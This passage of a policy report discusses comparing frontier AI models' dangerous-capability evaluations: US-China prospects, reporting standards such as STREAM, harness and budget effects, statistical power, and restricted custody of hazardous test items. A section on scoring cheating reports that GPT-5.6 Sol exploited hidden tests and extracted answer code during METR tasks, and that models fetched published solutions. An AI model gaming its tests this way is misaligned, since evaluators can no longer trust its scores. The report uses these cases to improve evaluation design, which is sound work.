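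The political rules would further complicate any suite shared by China and Western countries, because a combined "safety" score would reward behaviour that one side requires and the other considers censorship. A suite limited to biology, chemistry, cyber and autonomous AI research would avoid most of this disagreement.

### Prospects for common evaluation with the United States

The United States and China had not announced any common evaluation by the time their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The closest they have come is a stated intention to exchange best practices.

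The current US-China talks on AI began at the Beijing summit in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* also quotes him saying the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing would probably find it hard to accept a common benchmark suite on those terms.

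In September, the United States and China established a formal dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passage of the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and does not mention shared tests. President Trump was reluctant to go much further, saying "I'm not looking to open it up" and arguing that the United States had a lead of at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

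On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen talks to include an exchange of best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at the meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks. Neither account of the meeting reports an agreement on evaluation, though officials may have discussed it in private.

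Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that the United States and China might manage to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that even for notification, each government would need a domestic system for reporting serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that technical staff at existing safety institutes could do this work. The same staff could later compare testing methods.

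Less official contacts already exist. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries to work towards international consensus on safety testing (Concordia AI, 2024). Singapore is a useful host because it belongs to the international network and China does not.

Each side also tests the other's models without an agreement. Concordia runs its benchmarks on GPT and Claude, while CAISI and AISI have tested Kimi K3. As a modest next step, a Chinese and an American body could run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model, then compare their settings and scores. Because the model would be identical, any gap between the scores would have to come from the testing. The network's members have used joint exercises to find such differences in procedure. Neither country would have to reveal a hazardous test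 item or an unreleased model.

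## Common formats for reporting results

Developers can make their results easier to compare by describing their own tests in a standard form. This proposal is more modest than a common suite and easier to adopt, because no company has to hand over test items or wait for an institute to run tests.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., August 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its authors include staff of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes some of the tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The EU's AI Office already receives much of the same information from signatories of the code of practice, but under STREAM developers would publish it in their system cards.

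The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. No single evaluation has to meet all of them, because some apply only to tests graded by humans and others only to tests graded by an AI model. An evaluation earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. The information has to be in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

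The three criteria on threat relevance cover what the test measures, the kind of attacker the developer has in mind, which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question with its answer. An outsider can then check whether the test is relevant to the threat and whether the developer chose its cut-off before seeing the score. Some cut-offs are informative in only one direction. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates average 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score only means that the model needs further testing.

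Nine criteria cover how the developer built and marked the test. These include the number of questions, how the developer selected them if it used only part of a test, the form of the answers, and the qualifications of whoever wrote the marking scheme. Outsiders can use these details to spot a misleading score. For example, a model may look weak because the developer picked unusually hard questions, or strong because the automated marker came from the same model family and favoured its answers.

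The three criteria in the elicitation group are probably the most important for comparing models. The developer has to identify the version it tested, list the safeguards that were on, and describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits. Readers can then judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak testing. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, partly because removing them does not always raise the score. In one OpenAI system card, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests.

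Developers report a model's average score and often its best run, since a model that usually fails may still produce one dangerous answer. They also report the uncertainty in the scores, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. These details help readers judge whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain, and whether the developer has reported only its most flattering result.

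A separate group of items covers the baseline, which is usually the performance of human experts. Readers need to know who the experts were, how long they had, what tools they used and how the developer motivated them. Bored or rushed experts would score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If there are no human scores, the developer explains why and gives another reference point, such as a threshold that a panel of specialists agreed on.

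A developer can address the last five criteria, which cover interpretation, once for a whole set of evaluations. It states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how performance might improve over the next few months, how long the safety team had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed. Readers can give the conclusion less weight if the team had only two days.

A developer can leave hazardous details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's confirmation.

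### One entry, before and after

Suppose a developer has a benchmark called ProtocolFix (invented for this example), which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The system card contains one sentence about it: "On ProtocolFix the model scored 52%, below the level of human experts." Under STREAM, the entry might look like this:

| Group | New entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test measures whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work. Before testing, the developer decided that a score below 40%, the average for biology undergraduates, would be strong evidence that it could not. A typical question and answer follow, with sensitive details removed. |
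| Test construction | The model answered 120 questions, chosen at random from 200, in a few sentences each. Two microbiologists wrote the marking scheme and two others checked it. An AI model marked the answers and agreed with human experts on 94% of a random sample. |
| Elicitation | The release version had its safeguards on and refused 14 questions, which counted as wrong. The developer also tested a version trained not to refuse. Both had one attempt per question and no web search. |
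| Performance | Over 10 runs, the release version averaged 52% (95% interval 43% to 61%) and the version without refusals averaged 59% (50% to 68%). |
| Baseline | Twelve microbiologists averaged 57% (49% to 65%). They had eight hours, web access and a bonus for high scores. |
| Interpretation | The model may match experts at troubleshooting, so the developer is adding safeguards. A score below 40% without refusals would have changed this conclusion. Better tools could raise the score within six months. The safety team had nine days to consider the results, and one of its six members thought the test too easy to matter. |

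The new entry keeps the 52% score, but the original claim about it no longer holds because the model was refusing some of the questions. Without refusals, the model scored slightly higher than the experts, though the intervals overlap too much to say which is better. The experts could also search the web and the model could not, so the comparison may understate what an attacker could get from the model. Readers could not have learned any of this from the original sentence, but with the new entry they can ask for a further test with web search switched on.

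### What three developers disclosed in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had co-written STREAM, later applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). All three cards came out before STREAM, so the study shows what developers disclosed without being asked, rather than whether they complied with the standard. The cards were also among the most detailed of their time, so a typical card would probably have done worse.

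For most evaluations, two of the three researchers separately scored each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to comment. The study counts 23 criteria instead of 28 because it counts each set of alternatives, such as human and automated marking, as one.

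| System card | Criteria at least partly met | Useful details | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed another test | No confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual benchmarks | No sample from a private 33-question test on bioweapons knowledge |
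| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | No human scores |

Eight of the criteria were each fully met by at least one card on some evaluation, and another eight were partly met. Developers could therefore improve their reporting a good deal just by copying one another.

These gaps limited what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

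Two developers can cite the same benchmark and still have given their models different tests. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote its system card, so OpenAI could hardly have explained the difference.

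None of the cards met the other seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a specific account of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, contaminating their tests or revealing commercially valuable methods, but think that publishing a single question, redacted if necessary, carries little risk. Developers that weigh their evidence case by case may find it harder to say in advance what would change their minds, so Reed and colleagues ask them only for indicative results, which they could revise later.

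These findings are about cards from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, for instance, lists informational tests under a separate heading. This is in the spirit of STREAM, which requires developers to say when a test is not central to their safety assessment.

McCaslin and colleagues call the standard "version 1" and expect to revise it. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber operations or AI self-improvement. A version for cyber ranges would need extra entries, such as how much access the model had at the start and whether staff checked successful runs for cheating, since both have affected AISI's tests. Covering uplift studies would take more work. The standard has only preliminary guidance on them and cites clinical trial reporting rules as a model.

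### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

A complete set of STREAM entries is long for someone who just wants to choose a model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much shorter card, which the developer would fill in at release and display wherever the model is available. The card lists the languages and media (such as text or images) that the developer has tested, followed by the benchmarks for each capability and safety risk.

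Developers can choose any benchmarks, but they must name the metric and give a zero-shot score, meaning the result when the prompt contains no worked examples. The zero-shot column is meant to give readers a common basis for comparison, and developers can add scores from other kinds of prompting in the next column. When the researchers filled in a card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, they found zero-shot scores for only three of its nine capability benchmarks. Their card for Gemini Flash 2.0 lists 13 capability benchmarks and no zero-shot scores.

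Even a full column would be a poor guide to dangerous capability, because a zero-shot test involves very little elicitation.

The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that collects results already made public through leaderboards, evaluation programs and community contributions. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in another form, since developers rarely took up such documentation in the past. Their software matches different names for the same model or benchmark and combines the results in one searchable collection. By June, it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

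For each result, readers can see who reported it, whether the settings needed to repeat it are available, how well documented the benchmark is, and whether other sources got a different score. They can also trace a headline number to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from one part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

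In 96.5% of the collection's cases, the public information lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the software checks for only two settings: the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers gave neither setting, and the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields on average.

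Reporting was even worse for agentic tests, which provide much of the evidence about cyber capability. None of the results included the evaluation plan or the limits on the model's run, so readers could not tell whether a model had failed the task or run out of budget.

Independent checks were rare, as only one party reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Ghosh and colleagues could compare 181 sets of scores from several organisations, and 94 of them differed by more than their 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a disagreement that a reader who saw only one score would have had no reason to suspect. Some of the disagreements may be false alarms, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error and the software identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200.

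| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | The developer's system card | A short card by the developer | Software that gathers public results |
| Coverage | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Any capability or safety benchmark | Published benchmarks for language models |
| Best use | Judging one evaluation in depth | Getting a quick overview of a model | Finding gaps and conflicts across many results |
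| Main weakness | Takes effort to write and expertise to read | Too short for full elicitation details | Cannot recover settings that nobody published |

The formats could work together. Software like that behind Evaluation Cards can show which details are missing, but only developers can supply them, and STREAM lists what they should report.

### When a complete report misleads

Ghosh and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. They therefore give no grades or pass marks, but admit that they cannot fully prevent this misunderstanding. Dhar and colleagues worry similarly about "compliance washing", where a company satisfies a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, selectively positive or based on weak methods.

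STREAM is open to the same misuse. It acknowledges that a system card can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as readers have the information to find the flaws. The ProtocolFix entry would look just as thorough if the model had memorised half the questions during training and the developer had not noticed.

Completeness scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to a developer's care. The median benchmark in the Evaluation Cards collection scores 10.7%, which seems to reflect missing descriptions in one source more than anything the evaluators did. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a ready-made description that the software can import. Among the benchmarks GPT-5 was tested on, those with such a description score 93% and the others 11%.

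A format also risks locking in one view of what a complete evaluation contains. Ghosh and colleagues drew their list of fields from a review of 52 papers, and they say that this literature overrepresents English-language work and the largest models. They consider contamination one of the most discussed threats to benchmarks, but their format records it only in free-text notes that do not count towards completeness. A developer would therefore get credit for filling in a few easy fields but none for checking for contamination. Ghosh and colleagues plan to give contamination its own field and let outsiders propose other changes, though they worry that a successful format could crowd out alternatives.

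### What disclosure cannot settle

With a good common format, readers can tell whether two developers ran the same test in the same way. They can also check whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, and other evaluators can try to repeat the test if they can get the questions. But they still cannot rank two models that took different tests, however well both developers report them. Suppose both of these results come with perfect STREAM entries:

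| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Interpreting DNA sequences |
| Model's score | 72% | 55% |
| Human experts' score | 60% | 40% |

A's model has the higher score, but B's leads the experts by 15 points, compared with 12 for A's. Neither fact shows which model is more capable. A's questions may be easier. B's experts may have been less able or had less time, and a stronger group might have scored 50% and cut the model's lead to 5 points. Having the same people take both tests under the same conditions would not settle the question, because the tests measure different skills and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

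Readers lack information about how the two tests relate, and more disclosure would not provide it. They can get it only if some of the same models take both tests, which CAISI's single scale also requires. If A's model scored 48% on B's test, readers would have some evidence that B's model is better at interpreting DNA sequences. To run B's test, A would need the questions and a full account of how B ran it, and a good report can include at least that account.

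## Running the same test in the same way

Even if Developer A has the questions for Developer B's test and a full account of how B ran it, A must follow B's procedure closely for their scores to be comparable, because a score depends on both the model and the test conditions. If B's model scores higher but was allowed ten times as much computation, the extra computation may explain the difference. A common suite therefore needs a protocol, a set of rules that every developer follows when running the tasks.

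### What a protocol has to fix

At least eight settings can change a score or what readers make of it.

| Setting | Usually makes the model look more capable | Usually makes it look less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The latest checkpoint | An early checkpoint |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Harness and tools | Tools and memory that suit the model | A harness designed for another model |
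| Computing budget | High limits on tokens and time | Limits that cut off long attempts |
| Attempts | Several, with feedback after each | One |
| Grader | Gives credit for partial or loosely worded answers | Accepts only exact answers |
| Refusals | Left out of the count | Counted as wrong |
| Human baseline | Novices, or experts in a hurry | Experts with time, tools and a bonus |

Developers often start testing before a model is finished. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some are exploring ways to test a checkpoint close to the final model and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes are small, but these techniques are not yet reliable. A protocol could require developers to repeat part of the suite on the version they release.

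Some developers test a "low-refusal" version of their model, which has fewer safety restrictions, and sometimes fine-tune it further in the capability of concern. If one developer fine-tunes its model on virology and another only removes the refusals, their scores are not comparable, so the protocol has to specify which version to test.

An evaluator without a low-refusal version of the model has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 56% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. Without refusals it might have scored anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how many of the 20 it could have answered correctly.

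The computing budget has a large effect on cyber test results. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its two cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI also tested models on narrower cyber tasks, and they solved about 8% of these only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A low limit also affects some models more than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A low budget can therefore hide progress. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) finds that model rankings reverse as the token budget changes.

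On five of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They ran the test both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

Whether a test should give the model feedback depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked and try again, so feedback is realistic in many cyber tests. A novice following a faulty laboratory protocol might discover the fault only after days of failed work, so telling a model immediately that its answer was wrong would exaggerate how much it could help that novice.

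Developers should share a human baseline where possible, as well as using the same grader. This would make results comparable, and it would save money because long tasks take up a lot of experts' time. AISI has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, and acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goals itself. Although it is not a hazard test, it shows clearly how a harness can change a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

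The lower score came from the Standard harness, which has the same simple interface for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model, so Astra keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

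| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 point with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator could not correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level of effort, so a higher score does not always require a bigger budget.

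Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by about 55 points instead of 92. Astra was far ahead in both comparisons, but mixing harnesses could easily reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

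The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, and excluding those who gave up probably made it harder to beat. But the participants had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep its earlier reasoning.

Harness effects are usually much smaller than this in coding tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance.

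Some apparent harness effects are variation between runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 4 fewer of 15 tasks with its worst harness than with its best. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 more tasks when the researchers repeated the same test.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used such reruns to judge how much the harness matters, testing seven models in three coding harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. There were exceptions. On a larger set of tasks, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, apparently in part because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit. With a different model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hard tasks.

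No harness was best for every model, so the designers of a common suite cannot solve the problem just by finding a good one. They could instead run a few models in a second harness and repeat their runs in the first, to see whether the results differ between harnesses by more than chance would explain.

### Deciding how to score cheating

Tools sometimes let a model get the answer without doing the task. The models had web access in Liu and Han's early runs, and fetched the published solution in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

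METR had a harder decision to make when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

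| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The tests are software tasks, not hazard tests, though they are relevant to whether a model could automate AI research. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

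Each scoring rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure understates capability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for exploiting a flaw in the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a very capable model.

In a cyber evaluation, breaking into the scoring system may show hacking skill, but it does not show that the model can do the assigned task. A protocol should set the main rule for scoring runs with cheating in advance, and require evaluators to report how often the model cheated and what its score would be under the other rules. If evaluators can fix the flaw that allowed the cheating, they should fix it and rerun the affected tasks for every model.

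Evaluators should also word the tasks the same way. METR believes prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two developers could report different rates for the same model even if neither was trying to game the test.

### How many items a ranking needs

Identical conditions do not remove the effect of chance. Suppose Model A solves 70 of 100 items and Model B solves 62 of a different 100 from the same large pool. The standard error of the difference is

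√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point gap, from about −5 to +21 points. B could therefore be the better model, and A may just have had easier items.

Now suppose both models take the same 100 items, with these results:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 55 | 15 |
| A fails | 7 | 23 |

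The scores are still 70% and 62%, but neither model can have an easier set of items. The uncertainty now depends on the 22 items that only one model solved. The standard error is

√(15 + 7 − (15 − 7)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

The interval narrows to about −1 to +17 points. A is probably better, but 100 items are not quite enough to be confident.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is approximately

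*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* ÷ *d*²

Here *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on an item. In the example, *d* is 0.08 and *v* is 0.22 − 0.08², or about 0.214, so a firm ranking would require about 260 shared items. If the models were tested on separate samples of items, *v* would be about 0.446, and each model would need about 550 items.

Detecting smaller gaps requires many more items. If the true gap was 4 points and the models still disagreed on 22% of items, the comparison would need more than 1,000 shared items. At that level of disagreement, a suite the size of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

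Ranking several models also creates more opportunities for a false result. Five models make ten pairs, and with a standard correction for that many comparisons, the 8-point example would require about 445 items. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant after correction. A common suite should therefore report models as tied when the difference between them is not statistically significant.

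Expert-written biology questions are expensive, so designers may prefer to run each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces random variation in a model's answers, but it does not make the questions more representative of the subject. Five questions about the same laboratory protocol also provide less information than five about different protocols. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

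A paired comparison requires results for each question, so readers cannot make one from two overall scores. Developers could give their question-by-question results to one trusted body, which could publish the comparison without revealing the questions.

### A fixed protocol or the best effort for each model

Designers still have to decide whether to hold the conditions constant or adapt them to each model. A fixed protocol gives every model the same harness, prompts, tools and budget. It is relatively cheap to run and easy to check, and a developer cannot raise its model's score just by putting more work into the test. For this reason, ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for comparisons across companies.

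But testing models in the same way does not necessarily give them an equal chance to do well. In the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, a harness designed for Claude caused problems for OpenAI's models. McFadyen and colleagues similarly warn that comparable conditions do not guarantee full elicitation. A fixed protocol could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, and the error would be hard to notice if every score came from the same flawed setup.

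Best-effort elicitation comes closer to a model's maximum capability, which matters more for deciding on safeguards because an attacker will not stick to the standard harness if another works better. But the score also depends on the skill and persistence of whoever does the elicitation. If one team spends a month adapting its harness and another spends two days, the first team's model may score higher even if the second team's is more capable.

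The dispute would matter less if tailored harnesses raised every score by a similar amount. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks using a shared harness, each developer's own harness and an open-source one, and the ranking stayed the same. However, three models are too few to show that this holds generally, and Astra's results show that the choice of harness can greatly change an absolute score.

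The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompting when developers compare models, but for bottleneck assessments it recommends elicitation that matches what relevant attackers could achieve. These recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes. A common suite could do both in two rounds:

- In the standard round, every model takes the same items in the same harness, with safeguards off and several runs per item. Evaluators report the score at several token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so readers can see whether it is still rising.
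- In the best-effort round, a team has a fixed period, such as ten working days, to adapt the harness and prompts to each model. It practises on separate items, then freezes the setup and runs the scored items again.

The team needs the developer's help but should preferably be independent of the developer, which may not want its model to score high on a dangerous task. OpenAI's work with METR suggests this is feasible. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a guide for outside evaluators on setting up its Codex harness.

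Here is how the results might look for two models on a cyber suite, if the developers had agreed to strengthen safeguards at a score of 70%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard round, 1 million tokens | 50% | 42% |
| Standard round, 10 million tokens | 58% | 60% |
| Standard round, 50 million tokens | 61% | 71% |
| Best-effort round | 75% | 73% |

A leads at the smallest budget and B at the largest, so a single standard score would not show that B makes better use of extra computing. With only a few hundred items, the best-effort scores are too close to rank the models, but both are above 70%. If the suite had included only the standard round, A would have stayed below the threshold and avoided the stronger safeguards.

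The best-effort round would be expensive, so evaluators might limit it to models that come near the threshold in the standard round. They would have to define "near" generously, because Astra, at maximum effort, scored 36 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. A narrow margin would miss a model that underperformed by as much in a standard cyber test.

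## Keeping hazardous test items with restricted custodians

A shared protocol makes scores comparable only if every model takes the same questions, so someone has to decide who may see them. If the questions are public, outsiders can check the answers, judge whether the test measures a relevant skill and try to repeat the result. Epoch AI reviewed developers' biology evaluations and considered benchmarks the only kind whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available to analyse.

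Publishing a test question can spread hazardous information, especially if the answer is included, and can contaminate the training data of later models. Keeping the questions secret prevents both problems, but attackers may still be able to use published scores to choose a model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts the information from a biology evaluation by who should see it. Under its precautionary approach, developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe.

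| Tier | Who sees the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, general method, methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' background, limitations, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, full threat models\*, detailed analysis of the results\*, outline of elicitation methods\* |
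| 3 | The developer, and any evaluators or national security agencies that need the information | Training data, private datasets, specific vulnerabilities\* |

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. Asterisks mark the eight of the eighteen entries whose tier can depend on the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but might withhold the name of an unreleased model that gave unusually harmful answers and had weak safeguards. It would keep a vulnerability's details private until it had fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. In the meantime, it could tell a trusted network that a model was exploitable without saying which model or how.

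Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results are less likely to help an attacker. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer might publish little more than an overall risk level.

Publishing less detail about dangerous results is sensible for a single model, but it makes models difficult to compare, because readers could get a full account of a harmless model and one line about a dangerous one. If developers name every model except those with alarming results, readers can also guess why a name is missing. Developers using a common suite could reduce this problem by publishing the same few details for every model, whatever the result.

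The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many thought they should, but there was too little agreement for the Frontier Model Forum to put the methods in the public tier. The concern was that an attacker might copy them. As a compromise, a developer could publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or the general kind of technique it used, and share the rest with trusted networks.

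Under the STREAM standard, developers should publish their elicitation methods, but they can withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms it has seen them. This is better for comparing models, because two teams could each spend 50 hours on elicitation but use very different harnesses. Even if the details aren't public, someone outside the companies needs to see both setups.

Developers had already accepted the general principle of sharing more with trusted actors than with the public. *What information should be shared with whom* quotes voluntary commitments under which developers should be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They should still give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments.

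The Forum puts private datasets in its most restricted tier, but suggests in a footnote that evaluators might share proprietary test sets through trusted networks, including the Forum itself. This would let several developers use the same hazardous questions, but unlike using a custodian, it would give each company's staff a copy.

### A custodian's work

Suppose a custodian wants to test five developers' models on 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It commissions specialists to write the questions, then has other specialists check the answers and judge how hazardous each question is. It can rewrite or discard questions that reveal more than the test requires.

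The people who write the questions are the first who could leak them. According to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, contributors to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, had to sign non-disclosure agreements and avoid email and online editors such as Overleaf when working on the problems. Even under strict rules, a writer who asks a chatbot to improve the wording of a question may accidentally leave a copy in an AI company's logs before the test exists.

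The custodian then encrypts the questions, limits which staff can read them and records who does. A full set is a more attractive target for thieves than any single question, so the custodian might store parts of it separately. Departing employees may still remember questions they have read, which matters if they join one of the companies they tested.

Running the questions is the hardest step. If the custodian sends them through a developer's ordinary API, they reach the developer's servers as readable text. The developer can promise by contract not to log them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that they could still leak into training data by accident. Hazardous questions may be especially likely to be logged, since they look like the requests that misuse monitoring is meant to catch. The developer would have to exempt the custodian's account from any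 monitoring that saves suspicious prompts.

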